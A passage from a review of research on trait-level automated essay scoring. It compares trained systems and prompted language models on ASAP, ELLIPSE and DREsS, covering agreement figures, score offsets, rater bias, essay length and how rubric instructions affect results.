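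RaDME needs a large model only during training. The teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, is given an essay with its human trait scores and writes one sentence to justify each score. The student, the larger T5, learns to write the trait name, the score and then the justification, one trait at a time. In its developers' comparison, RaDME has a higher average than RMTS and SaMRL. Without the justifications, the same student averages only 0.664, lower than any version of ArTS in the comparison, so some of the benefit of the justifications may come from offsetting the harm of scoring traits separately.

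HiFTS, a system by Yang and colleagues, writes feedback before it gives scores. It starts with the whole essay, then moves to groups of traits and finally to single traits. The version based on Qwen3-4B, an open model, averages 0.711.

The highest figures come from a different approach. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyScore*, use BERT to estimate the writer's ability $\theta$ on trait $t$, and convert it into a score with a relative of the Rasch model from the study of 80 raters:

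$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = a_t(\theta - b_{t,k})$$

As in the Rasch model, each step up the scale has its own difficulty, here $b_{t,k}$. The new term, $a_t$, measures how sharply the trait separates strong writers from weak ones. The formula has no term for rater severity, so the learned difficulties include its effect. Removing this layer lowers the average from 0.735 to 0.682.

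The table gives the QWK for each trait, averaged over the writing tasks scored for that trait. The HiFTS results are for its Qwen2.5 version, the one for which Yang and colleagues report every trait.

| Trait | Essays | ArTS | SaMRL (larger T5) | RMTS (GPT) | HiFTS | PsyScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 12,978 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.761 |
| Prompt adherence | 7,103 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.762 |
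| Language | 7,103 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.708 |
| Narrativity | 7,103 | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.749 |
| Organisation | 5,875 | 0.672 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.707 |
| Conventions | 5,875 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.684 | 0.733 |
| Word choice | 4,306 | 0.679 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.725 |
| Sentence fluency | 4,306 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.688 | 0.725 |
| Style | 1,569 | 0.721 | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.715 | 0.683 |
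| Voice | 723 | 0.570 | 0.627 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.740 |
| Overall | 12,978 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.790 |

The essay counts show how many scored essays there are for each trait. ArTS, SaMRL and RMTS use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the essays into five parts and tests on each in turn, so every essay is tested once. Xia and colleagues used a different split and tested on 20% of the essays, which leaves only about 145 for voice. Their figures are not directly comparable with the others, and the jump to 0.740 for voice needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

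Most of the apparent improvement from ArTS to SaMRL on voice comes from the larger T5 rather than from reinforcement learning. Small differences on voice also mean little. Do and colleagues report 0.621 for the larger ArTS in the SaMRL experiments but 0.603 for the same kind of system in the RaDME comparison, a gap three times the gain from reinforcement learning.

The figures for voice and style look better when compared with how well human raters agree. The trait scales that Do and colleagues list for tasks 7 and 8 have twice the range of a single rater's, so the systems seem to be tested against the sum of two raters' scores. For voice, the two raters' QWK with each other was 0.47. If QWK behaves roughly like a correlation, a scorer as accurate as one rater would get about 0.55 against that sum, and a perfect scorer about 0.80. For style, these values are 0.62 and 0.84. On both traits,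 the trained systems predict the raters' scores at least as well as another rater probably would.

These results do not automatically carry over to another language and rubric. On the Chinese essays in CFMS-34, ArTS averages 0.149 over the 20 traits that Yang and colleagues tested, and RMTS averages 0.303. HiFTS reaches 0.453 with Qwen3-4B. The training set had fewer than 800 essays, and human raters also had trouble agreeing on many of these traits, but neither fact explains why ArTS does so much worse than the older neural systems, one of which reaches 0.396.

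### Writing tasks that are new to the system

All the ASAP figures in the table come from systems trained on hundreds of scored essays on the same question as the test essays. This is realistic for a large testing programme but not for a teacher who sets a new question every week.

Part of what a system learns is specific to the task. When Do and colleagues left the task number out of the input to ArTS, the average fell from 0.695 to 0.671. Word choice dropped from 0.679 to 0.644, but content hardly changed. The essay presumably already indicated the topic, so the number may have helped the model apply that task's scoring standard.

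To measure performance on unseen tasks, researchers usually train on all ASAP tasks but one and test on the one they left out. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring*, list the results of MOOSE, a strong system for this setting that combines BERT with linguistic features. Li and Ng ran two older systems themselves, one by Kumar and colleagues on familiar tasks and one called PMAES on unseen tasks. Putting each pair side by side gives a rough idea of the loss:

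| Trait | SaMRL, familiar | MOOSE, unseen | Loss | Kumar, familiar | PMAES, unseen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.735 | 0.651 | 0.084 | 0.612 | 0.488 | 0.124 |
| Prompt adherence | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.102 | 0.682 | 0.504 | 0.178 |
| Language | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.079 | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.156 |
| Narrativity | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.063 | 0.652 | 0.492 | 0.160 |
| Organisation | 0.682 | 0.652 | 0.030 | 0.511 | 0.448 | 0.063 |
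| Conventions | 0.685 | 0.604 | 0.081 | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.055 |
| Word choice | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.014 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.691 | 0.643 | 0.048 | 0.571 | 0.517 | 0.054 |

Each loss mixes the effect of an unseen task with the difference between two systems. Still, the loss is largest for prompt adherence in both pairs, and larger for content than for organisation, word choice or sentence fluency. This makes sense because what counts as relevant content depends on the question. The small loss for organisation is harder to interpret. Good organisation may look much the same whatever the topic, or the systems may rely on a feature such as length, which also works for any topic.

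The pattern also has exceptions. Choi and colleagues also list a network fitted to features chosen from a pool of 1,535. On unseen tasks it gets 0.592 for content but only 0.478 for organisation and 0.439 for conventions.

Voice and style are missing because raters scored each on only one task, so when researchers leave that task out, the system has no scores for the trait to learn from. Li and Ng object to the method more generally because a system scoring narratives in this setting has learned mostly from arguments and responses to texts, which raters scored with different rubrics.

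Even when two tasks are of the same kind, a system trained on one can score the other much less reliably. Tasks 1 and 2 are both argumentative, but DistilBERT gets 0.67 for organisation on task 1 when trained on task 1 and 0.36 when trained on task 2. On task 2, it gets 0.59 when trained on task 2 and 0.56 when trained on task 1. Content shows the same imbalance. A school using a system trained on a different task would need some scored essays of its own to find out how well the system scores them.

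Researchers have tried to give systems information that still applies when the writing task changes. ProTACT (2023) takes the text of the task as input along with the essay, and uses the relations between traits. TRATES (2025) has a language model turn a trait's rubric into specific questions and answer them for each essay. A simple regression then learns to predict the trait score from the answers and some general features. This approach is attractive because questions such as "Does the essay have a conclusion?" apply to any topic.

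*When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests a fine-tuned language model on a harder task, scoring essays under rubrics it did not see in training. The study uses 500 student essays scored on six dimensions of critical thinking. Describing the essays through general traits, such as how explicit the main claim is and how well the ideas connect, helped the model. Training on the target essays' scores under other rubrics also helped, and more of these scores helped further. This second method is of limited use to a teacher with unscored essays, since someone must first score them on other dimensions.

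### Trained and prompted models on the same essays

A prompted model needs no scored essays, so it matters how much accuracy training adds. Choi and colleagues tried several ways of prompting small open models to score essays from ASAP++. In absolute scoring, the model uses a short rubric to give each essay a score from 1 to 5. In comparative scoring, it picks which of two essays is better on the trait. Each essay is compared with 16 others, in both orders, and its share of wins becomes its score. A third version adds 20 human-scored essays to absolute scoring. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those for SaMRL, which was trained on about 10,000 scored essays.

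| Trait | Absolute, no examples | Comparative | Absolute, 20 scored essays | SaMRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.414 | 0.546 | 0.643 | 0.735 |
| Prompt adherence | 0.250 | 0.601 | 0.561 | 0.751 |
| Language | 0.454 | 0.595 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Narrativity | 0.257 | 0.626 | 0.521 | 0.728 |
| Organisation | 0.141 | 0.452 | 0.561 | 0.682 |
| Conventions | 0.133 | 0.419 | 0.512 | 0.685 |
| Word choice | 0.353 | 0.459 | 0.651 | 0.688 |
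| Sentence fluency | 0.384 | 0.502 | 0.690 | 0.691 |
| Style | 0.080 | 0.395 | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| Voice | 0.137 | 0.241 | 0.566 | 0.627 |

Without examples, the absolute scores for organisation and conventions are close to useless. But the same model does much better when it only has to choose between two essays, so it can evidently tell better organisation from worse to some extent. Much of its difficulty seems to lie in matching the raters' scale. Twenty scored essays supply some of that information, and they bring sentence fluency and language level with SaMRL. Organisation, conventions and style remain well behind. (On ELLIPSE, 20 examples worked less well than five, so more examples are not always better.)

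Training also needs enough data to work well. DualBERT, which processes an essay both sentence by sentence and as a whole, averages 0.451 when trained on 20 scored essays, while Llama averages 0.603 with the same number of examples.

Choi and colleagues also developed CAnUSe, a method for training without any human scores. It trains DualBERT on the results of the 10% of comparisons in which the language model was most confident. With Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the average is 0.579, about 82% of SaMRL's. The figure is 0.568 for organisation and 0.558 for conventions, but only 0.403 for voice.

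The second direct comparison includes a much larger prompted model. Favero and colleagues trained BigBird, a BERT-type model for long texts, on 1,069 of the task 1 essays and tested it on 357 others. Their preferred version uses a method called CORAL, which takes into account the order of the three score levels. For each trait, it predicts whether the essay is better than weak and whether it is better than fair. A simpler version treats the three levels as separate categories with no order.

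| Trait | Ministral-3 8B, prompted | GPT-5.1, prompted | BigBird, separate categories | BigBird, ordered levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Organisation | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Word choice | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Conventions | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

BigBird with ordered levels does best on every trait, but the simpler BigBird, trained on the same essays, roughly matches the prompted models and does worse than them on content. How a system is trained therefore matters about as much as whether it is trained on human scores. Favero and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs between levels to maximise QWK on a separate set of essays. They made no such adjustment for the prompted models, which probably explains part of the gap.

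The choice of measure also matters. Weighted F1 measures how often a model assigns the right level, and an error of one level counts the same as a larger one. By this measure, Ministral scores slightly higher than BigBird with ordered levels on conventions (0.70 and 0.67) and sentence fluency (0.67 and 0.65). But a model can get a good F1 by giving most essays the most common level, which does little to help students at either end of the scale.

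Favero and colleagues suggest that the prompted models' low agreement on the language traits reflects ambiguity in the traits themselves. Their results for word choice are evidence against this. BigBird's agreement with the human scores is highest on that trait, at 0.61, so those scores must contain a fairly consistent pattern that the prompted models did not reproduce. The pattern might reflect good vocabulary or a habit of the annotator.

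Training, then, mainly familiarises a system with a particular set of raters and their scale. The trained system has a large advantage on the tasks it has learned from, at least over small models and GPT-5.1. Neither comparison includes a frontier model newer than GPT-5.1, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### What the systems may copy from the raters

A system trained on raters' scores will match those raters more closely whether it learns their standards or their biases, and the measured agreement doesn't distinguish between the two. The problem is worst on ASAP tasks 1 to 6, where there are no scores from a second rater to offset the annotator's habits.

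A bias towards long essays is the clearest suspect. As a deliberately simple baseline, Choi and colleagues built a scorer called EASY from three features: the number of words, the number of different words and the share of words that a grammar-correcting model leaves alone. The score is

$$\log(1+n_{\text{words}})\cdot\log(1+n_{\text{different words}})\cdot\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,G\big)$$

where $G$ measures grammatical correctness and $\alpha$ says how little grammar should matter for the trait. They took the values of $\alpha$ from suggestions by the chatbot Claude, so the formula learns nothing from human scores. It still gets 0.585 for content, 0.506 for organisation and 0.499 for conventions, well above Llama's absolute scores without examples. EASY has no information about the order of an essay's ideas. Its result for organisation means that a scorer can get most of the way to a respectable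 QWK on this trait without looking at organisation.

Length is less useful for predicting scores in ICLE++, where most essays are of similar length. Li and Ng took several systems that had done well on ASAP and trained and tested them on ICLE++. The systems' QWK for organisation fell to between 0.06 and 0.14, although the human raters reached 0.71 with each other. The QWK for sentence structure was higher, at up to 0.40. In ASAP, the number of different words has a correlation of 0.69 with the overall score, while the best of the same 86 features in ICLE++ reaches only 0.31. The drop is probably due in part to the smaller size of the collection and the bunching of scores, since about half the essays got a 3 for organisation. But the agreement between human raters shows that the essays differed in ways that readers could recognise.

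A general impression of an essay can also influence its individual trait scores, which is known as a halo effect. Before HiFTS scores an essay, a BERT model estimates the essay's overall quality and passes the estimate to HiFTS. With Qwen2.5, this raises the QWK for conventions from 0.635 to 0.684 and for voice from 0.597 to 0.626. Yang and colleagues present the estimate as a way to keep long feedback consistent, but giving a human rater such an estimate could encourage a halo effect. Agreement may improve because the skills are correlated, because the annotators' scores contain a halo effect, or both.

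ArTS has a similar weakness because it writes the conventions score just before the organisation score. If the two are usually close in the training data, the model learns that a 2 for conventions makes a 5 for organisation unlikely. This is a reasonable assumption for most essays and raises average agreement, but it would push the organisation score for the school-bus passage in the wrong direction.

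Models trained to justify their scores can still learn raters' mistakes. In RaDME, the teacher model is given the human scores and has to justify them, whether or not they are right. In one example from Do and colleagues, a short essay about patience has a human score of 2 out of 6 for organisation, and the teacher's justification is that the essay lacks a clear and logical structure. That seems fair for this essay. But if a rater had given a well-organised essay a 2 because of its spelling, the teacher would still have had to justify the score by criticising the structure, and the student model would have learned both the wrong score and the unfounded justification.

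## Agreement of prompted models with human trait scores

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Agreement between prompted models and human raters ranged from chance level (a QWK of 0.00) to near-perfect (0.97). Although 37 of the studies used analytic rubrics, the way researchers report their results mostly prevents readers from working out which traits models score well.

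### What the research syntheses say about traits

Li and colleagues did not calculate an average across studies. They had QWK values for 38 studies, only correlations for 22, and other measures for the remaining five. QWK and correlation shouldn't be averaged together, because correlation ignores how severely a model scores. Some studies also reported only their best result, while others reported an average over several models or sets of instructions, or every value. An average across these studies would measure neither best nor typical agreement.

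It is not clear which studies tested prompted models. Li and colleagues tried to record whether each of the 65 studies they reviewed had fine-tuned its model, but gave up because this was unclear in too many papers. At least one, the study on RMTS, tested a trained system.

When a study reported several values, Li and colleagues recorded the lowest and the highest. This is a reasonable way to handle dozens of figures per study, but it hides the differences between traits. They would record 0.20–0.57 for a study that found a QWK of 0.57 for cohesion and 0.20 for grammar, for one that found the reverse, and for one that got those two values on a single trait from a good model and a bad one. In one of the 65 studies, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across different models, instructions and essay collections, and the range alone doesn't show which of these made the difference.

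Huang, Palermo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 scoring studies in *An Early Review of Generative Language Models in Automated Writing Evaluation*. They concluded that language models can approximate human scoring, but that researchers have largely neglected validity and fairness. Li and colleagues counted 14 of the 29 studies as using ASAP, so the conclusion depends heavily on one collection and its particular traits.

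The most informative synthesis on traits is a scoping review by Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (2026). It covers 46 studies of argumentative writing, only 16 of which analysed results trait by trait. The studies used 29 essay collections with 82 different trait names between them, and the same name can mean different things in different collections. Nine collections have a trait called content. In one, a Chinese entrance exam, content means that the arguments are complete and on topic. In another, the arguments must also be clear and supported by details. A model could therefore do well on content in one collection and badly in the other without any change in its ability.

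Of the 24 studies in the review that reported QWK, 14 had values above 0.60, and seven of those 14 had fine-tuned a model. None of the ten studies with lower values had done so, although one had used reinforcement learning from raters' judgements. The "substantial" agreement often reported between language models and human raters therefore comes partly from trained systems.

Favero and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the direction of errors. Models scored too high in 12 studies and too low in 13, and two studies found no bias. Scale compression was more consistent, with 13 studies reporting that models avoided the highest and lowest scores.

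### Early results with ChatGPT and Llama 2

Kundu and Barbosa tested GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which are now several generations old, but their study still shows how easily a trait-level result can mislead.

For ASAP task 7, a narrative about patience, each model received the writing task, the essay and the raters' rubric, and was asked for four trait scores and a total. The table shows how the models' scores correlate with those of the two human raters.

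| Trait, task 7 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and content | 0.07–0.10 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Organisation | 0.10 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Style | 0.12–0.15 | 0.27–0.28 |
| Conventions | 0.18–0.19 | 0.34–0.37 |
| Total | 0.18–0.19 | 0.38–0.40 |

Both models' scores correlated best with the human scores on conventions, though not by much. Correlation doesn't measure severity, and both models scored far more harshly than the human raters, whose totals averaged 8.0, compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 2.7 for Llama. GPT-3.5 gave trait scores outside the permitted range to 19 essays and Llama did so to 16. Llama also gave one essay a total of 26, when the maximum was 15.

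On task 1, the argumentative essay about computers, Llama's results look much better. Its scores have correlations of 0.60 with the human scores for organisation, 0.59 for word choice and 0.59 for conventions, and the other two traits are within 0.02 of these. But Kundu and Barbosa had asked for only one overall score per essay on this task, and compared that same number with each of the five human trait scores. Llama hadn't scored organisation at all. A correlation of 0.6 with a human trait score is therefore possible for a model that makes no distinction between traits, at least on essays where the human trait scores rise and fall together. (GPT-3.5's overall scores had correlations of only 0.33 to 0.36 with the trait scores.)

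### Five open models on three collections

Kucia and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of traits. They used Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. Each model scored the essays in ELLIPSE and DREsS on every trait, and gave each essay in ASAP 2.0 one overall score.

Every model received two versions of the instructions. The short version assigned the role of expert essay grader and listed the trait names and the scale. The long version added the full rubric, with a description of every score level. The table gives QWK averaged over the traits, with the mean signed error in brackets.

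| Model | ELLIPSE, trait names | ELLIPSE, full rubric | DREsS, trait names | DREsS, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 (−0.66) | 0.24 (−0.83) | 0.41 (−0.19) | 0.39 (−0.34) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.20 (−1.06) | 0.21 (−1.04) | 0.37 (−0.39) | 0.34 (−0.60) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 (−1.04) | 0.17 (−1.16) | 0.27 (−0.64) | 0.22 (−0.85) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 (−1.57) | 0.10 (−1.49) | 0.09 (−1.33) | 0.07 (−1.49) |
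| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.08 (−1.39) | 0.08 (−1.27) | 0.12 (−1.11) | 0.10 (−1.29) |

Every average error is negative, meaning that the models score essays lower than human raters do, and the GPT-OSS models score more than a point too low on a 1-to-5 scale. Larger models are not always more accurate. The 405-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the 70-billion-parameter one on both collections, and it is also more severe.

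On ASAP 2.0, the 70B model has a QWK of 0.53 with the short instructions and 0.60 with the long ones. Kucia and colleagues conclude that models agree with people better on overall quality than on separate traits. That may be true, but the overall scores come from ASAP 2.0 and the trait scores from ELLIPSE, and the two datasets have different essays, raters and scales. Human scores are also more spread out in ASAP 2.0 than for any ELLIPSE trait, and a wider spread raises QWK by itself.

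### A constant offset and inconsistent scoring

Llama 3.1 70B's average of 0.32 on ELLIPSE combines a respectable result for cohesion with very poor ones for grammar and conventions. The next table gives the model's results for each trait with the short instructions. The last column estimates the QWK after adding a constant to the model's scores to remove its average error.

| Trait | SD of human scores | SD of model scores | Mean signed error | QWK | QWK without the offset |
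|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ELLIPSE** | | | | | |
| Cohesion | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.566 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.48 | 0.414 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 0.278 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | 0.66 | 0.49 | −0.74 | 0.247 | 0.45 |
| Conventions | 0.67 | 0.60 | −1.05 | 0.219 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 | −1.04 | 0.203 | 0.49 |
| **DREsS** | | | | | |
| Language | 0.79 | 0.72 | −0.50 | 0.458 | 0.56 |
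| Organisation | 0.93 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0.393 | 0.41 |
| Content | 0.99 | 0.70 | +0.18 | 0.391 | 0.40 |

(SD is the standard deviation. Phraseology is the use of idioms and of words that usually go together, according to the trait definitions in *Context is Enough* (2025).)

The estimates in the last column come from the second form of the QWK formula. A constant offset adds the same amount, its square, to the numerator and the denominator. Taking it out of both gives

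$$\text{QWK without the offset} = \text{QWK}\times\frac{s_h^2+s_m^2+(\bar m-\bar h)^2}{s_h^2+s_m^2}$$

For grammar, this is 0.203 × 1.85/0.77, or 0.49. The results are approximate because Kucia and colleagues averaged each figure over two parts of the collection and because a real correction couldn't raise scores above 5.

Removing the offset changes the results for grammar and conventions most. They go from the worst traits in the table, with less than half the QWK for cohesion, to close to syntax and ahead of vocabulary. So the model can tell better grammar from worse about as well as it can judge several other traits, but it scores nearly everyone about a point too low. The mean absolute error for grammar, which ignores the direction of mistakes, is 1.06, almost the same as the average shortfall of 1.04, so the model hardly ever scored grammar too high.

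For content, by contrast, the average error is only 0.18 points, and removing it raises QWK only from 0.39 to 0.40. The model scores some essays too high and others too low, so the errors nearly cancel out in the average. The individual errors are large, with a standard deviation of about 0.94 after the average error is removed, compared with 0.99 if the model had given every essay the average human score.

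A few human-scored essays can correct the first kind of error because it is the same for every student. A teacher who finds that the model's grammar scores are about a point too low on 25 essays can add a point to the next hundred. For content, the teacher could learn from those 25 essays that the model is often wrong, but not whether its score for the next essay is too high or too low. Correcting content scores would require information about each essay, which means improving the scorer itself. Averaging repeated scores wouldn't help either, because Kucia and colleagues used settings that make the model's output nearly the same each time.

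The model's scores are less spread out than the human raters' on all nine traits, and the difference is greatest for content (0.70 against 0.99). Kucia and colleagues point to this scale compression as a likely reason why agreement can be low when average error is small, but it explains little of the low agreement on content. Stretching the model's content scores to the human spread, as well as removing the offset, would raise QWK only to about 0.42. Agreement on content is low mostly because the model ranks the essays differently from the raters.

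Some of that disagreement may come from the raters. DREsS essays can have as few as one rater each. According to Favero and colleagues, the dataset combines ASAP tasks 1, 2, 7 and 8 with essays by Asian learners of English, all converted to a common rubric. If every essay on those four tasks was kept, nearly 70% of the DREsS essays that Kucia and colleagues used are by American school pupils. The scores include the single annotator's for tasks 1 and 2, and converting several scales into one could have added more noise. But noise can't explain all the disagreement. For a perfect model to correlate with a rater at only 0.42, two such raters would have to correlate with each other at about 0.18, which is far below the usual level for content.

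### How many human-scored essays it takes to find a bias

To find out how many essays it takes to reveal a bias, Kucia and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of five essays, then of ten, and so on in steps of five. They stopped at the first sample size for which the middle 95% of the samples' average errors were all above or all below zero.

On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough to detect bias for at least 90% of the combinations of model, trait, instructions and part of the collection, and no combination needed more than 85. The number varied more on DREsS, where the median was also five but some combinations needed more than 170 essays, one needed 650, and two showed no detectable bias at any sample size. The figures below are for single traits scored by Llama 3.1 70B with the short instructions, with one number for each of the two parts of the collection.

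| Trait | Essays needed |
|---|---|
| ELLIPSE grammar | 5 and 5 |
| ELLIPSE conventions | 5 and 5 |
| ELLIPSE vocabulary | 5 and 10 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion | 70 and 85 |
| DREsS language | 20 and 10 |
| DREsS content | 95 and 100 |
| DREsS organisation | 525 and 25 |

The results follow a simple rule. If the average error is $b$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the sample size needed is roughly

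$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{b}\right)^2$$

For cohesion, with $b = 0.12$ and $s$ about 0.56, the rule gives 85 essays. A high number means that the bias, or average error, is small compared with the scatter, but the scatter itself may still be too large.

Detecting a bias also takes fewer essays than measuring it well enough to correct it. Five essays can show that the grammar scores are too low, but the estimated offset could easily be wrong by half a point, which is a full step on this scale. Estimating it to within a quarter of a point takes about 25 essays, by the same formula with 0.25 in place of $b$. That is still few, and Kucia and colleagues are right to recommend correcting the offset before considering anything as expensive as fine-tuning.

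The correction needs to come from similar essays, though. The figures for organisation in DREsS are 525 for the undergraduates' classroom essays and 25 for the older collections. By the rule above, the bias was more than four times as large in the older collections, relative to the scatter, even though the model, the instructions and the name of the trait were the same. A correction from one set would have been wrong for the other. (Researchers have also used small sets of scored essays for fuller calibration, which adjusts the spread of the scores as well as their average.)

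### Short and long instructions

Kucia and colleagues changed only the instructions and found that giving models a list of trait names produced a higher QWK than giving them the full rubric on eight of the nine traits. Li and colleagues found higher agreement in studies that gave models detailed rubrics and sample essays, but those studies differed in many other ways.

The table again shows Llama 3.1 70B. The correlations are calculated from the published QWK values, average errors and standard deviations.

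| Trait | QWK, names | QWK, rubric | Error, names | Error, rubric | Correlation, names | Correlation, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ELLIPSE** | | | | | | |
| Cohesion | 0.566 | 0.412 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Syntax | 0.414 | 0.265 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Vocabulary | 0.278 | 0.236 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Phraseology | 0.247 | 0.132 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
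| Conventions | 0.219 | 0.200 | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grammar | 0.203 | 0.163 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **DREsS** | | | | | | |
| Language | 0.458 | 0.414 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Organisation | 0.393 | 0.362 | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Content | 0.391 | 0.407 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Kucia and colleagues suggest that long trait descriptions interfere with one another, making the model less consistent and stricter. The figures support the claim about strictness. The correlations hardly differ between the two versions, except for syntax, so the rubric left the model's ordering of the essays mostly unchanged. QWK for cohesion fell from 0.57 to 0.41 entirely because of the larger offset. For grammar, the offset shrank a little with the rubric, but the model used a much narrower range of scores (a standard deviation of 0.37, down from 0.54), which lowered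 QWK.

The trait names are the better choice for someone who uses the raw scores, at least with this model. Someone who plans to correct the scores with a small sample of human scores will lose little by including the rubric, and may want it for other reasons, such as explaining scores to students.

The same thing happens with the overall scores in ASAP 2.0, where the rubric raises QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 but the calculated correlation is about 0.61 either way. Exact agreement rises from 17% to 47%, partly, it seems, because of the format of the scores. With the short instructions, the average absolute error was 0.73 points, which is too small for 17% exact agreement unless the model gave some essays fractional scores, and those could never match a human score exactly.

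These findings don't show whether rubrics help in general. All 46 studies in the scoping review by Favero and colleagues put the rubric in the instructions, and few tested its effect. Adding other kinds of information improved results in 11 studies and made no difference or worsened them in four. Other experiments have varied the instructions in more ways than Kucia and colleagues did.

### Why grammar and conventions scores are too low

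Kucia and colleagues think the model is severe on grammar and conventions in ELLIPSE because it scores mainly for formal correctness, whereas human raters are more forgiving if they can follow what the student means. They also point out that their instructions didn't mention the writers' age or first language. Without that information, a model may judge a 14-year-old who is still learning English by the standard of an educated native speaker.

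The rubric's wording allows for this. As quoted in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the ELLIPSE rubric gives a 2 for grammar to an essay with "many errors", a 3 to one with "some errors" and a 4 to one with "minimal errors". It doesn't define "many". Raters who have read hundreds of essays by English learners may consider 15 errors on a page "some", while a model may classify them as "many". That difference lowers the score by a full point, about the size of the bias. It would also explain why adding the rubric did so little to make the grammar and conventions scores less severe.

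The human scores may not follow the number of errors very closely. For ASAP task 1, Kundu and Barbosa compared the ASAP++ conventions scores with the output of two automatic language checkers. The scores had a correlation of between −0.05 and −0.09 with spelling errors, −0.04 with grammar errors and 0.63 with essay length. Longer essays contain more errors because they contain more words, so raw counts understate how much the annotator cared about errors, and errors per hundred words would have been a better measure. Even so, it is odd for a conventions score to depend so much on length. A model that counted errors accurately would disagree with these scores, but it would not necessarily be wrong.

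*Generative artificial intelligence for automated writing evaluation* (2026), a systematic review of 96 studies from 2022 to early 2025, is more favourable about how models handle surface errors. It concludes that models agree with human raters on surface-level accuracy, though their validity remains in doubt. This conclusion and the less favourable findings could both be right if the studies used different measures. Llama 3.1 70B does nearly as well on conventions as on cohesion by correlation (0.52 and 0.58), but less than half as well by QWK.

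A model's severity also depends on the essay collection. On DREsS, the same model scores language, a trait that includes grammar, only half a point too low. Kucia and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, so it is unclear how much of the severity comes from the model's training and how much from the essays, the raters and the missing background information.

### Essay length

Longer essays tend to get higher scores from human raters, and it would be natural to expect language models to exaggerate this. Kucia and colleagues compared the correlation between word count and score for the human raters and for Llama 3.1 70B:

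| Collection | Human raters | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (overall score) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (traits) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (traits) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The model's overall scores depend much less on essay length than the raters' do. Kucia and colleagues count this in the model's favour, because they think human raters tend to confuse length with quality. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), a study of open models on the same collection, also found only a weak relation between length and the models' scores, but treated it as an error pattern. When a few dozen human-scored essays were used to set the scale, length alone predicted the raters' scores better than any of the language models did.

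Which view is right depends on why the raters favoured longer essays. A student who writes twice as much has usually developed the argument further, and a rater who rewards that development is following the rubric. These correlations can't distinguish rewarding development from preferring length itself.

The difference on ELLIPSE is more worrying for trait scores because five of its six traits concern language, where there is less reason for length to matter, yet the model's scores correlate with length more strongly than the raters' do. The correlation is still modest at 0.33, which means length accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the model's scores.

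### Limits of this evidence

Kucia and colleagues compared the model's scores with only one reference score per essay. They had no separate measure of how well people agree on each trait in these collections, so their results don't show how close a QWK of 0.57 for cohesion is to what a second rater would achieve. The model also scored each essay only once for each set of instructions, so they could not measure repeatability.

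The ELLIPSE results also apply specifically to English learners. A model that scores their grammar a point too low might be less severe with native speakers, whose errors are different and often fewer. The finding most likely to hold for other writers is the more general one that average error and inconsistency can vary separately across traits.

Kucia and colleagues left out proprietary models so that others could repeat their work. Their best model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. Newer models may have a different offset, or none, so anyone using one would have to measure it again. An average error close to zero would not show whether a newer model is also more consistent on content and organisation.

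### The lack of evidence on voice

Neither the three collections in the Kucia study nor the two ASAP tasks that Kundu and Barbosa used have scores for voice. The nearest trait in the ASAP tasks is style in task 7, where Llama 2's scores had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.28 with the raters' scores. But style in that rubric is a different trait from voice, and Llama 2 is too old to be a useful guide.

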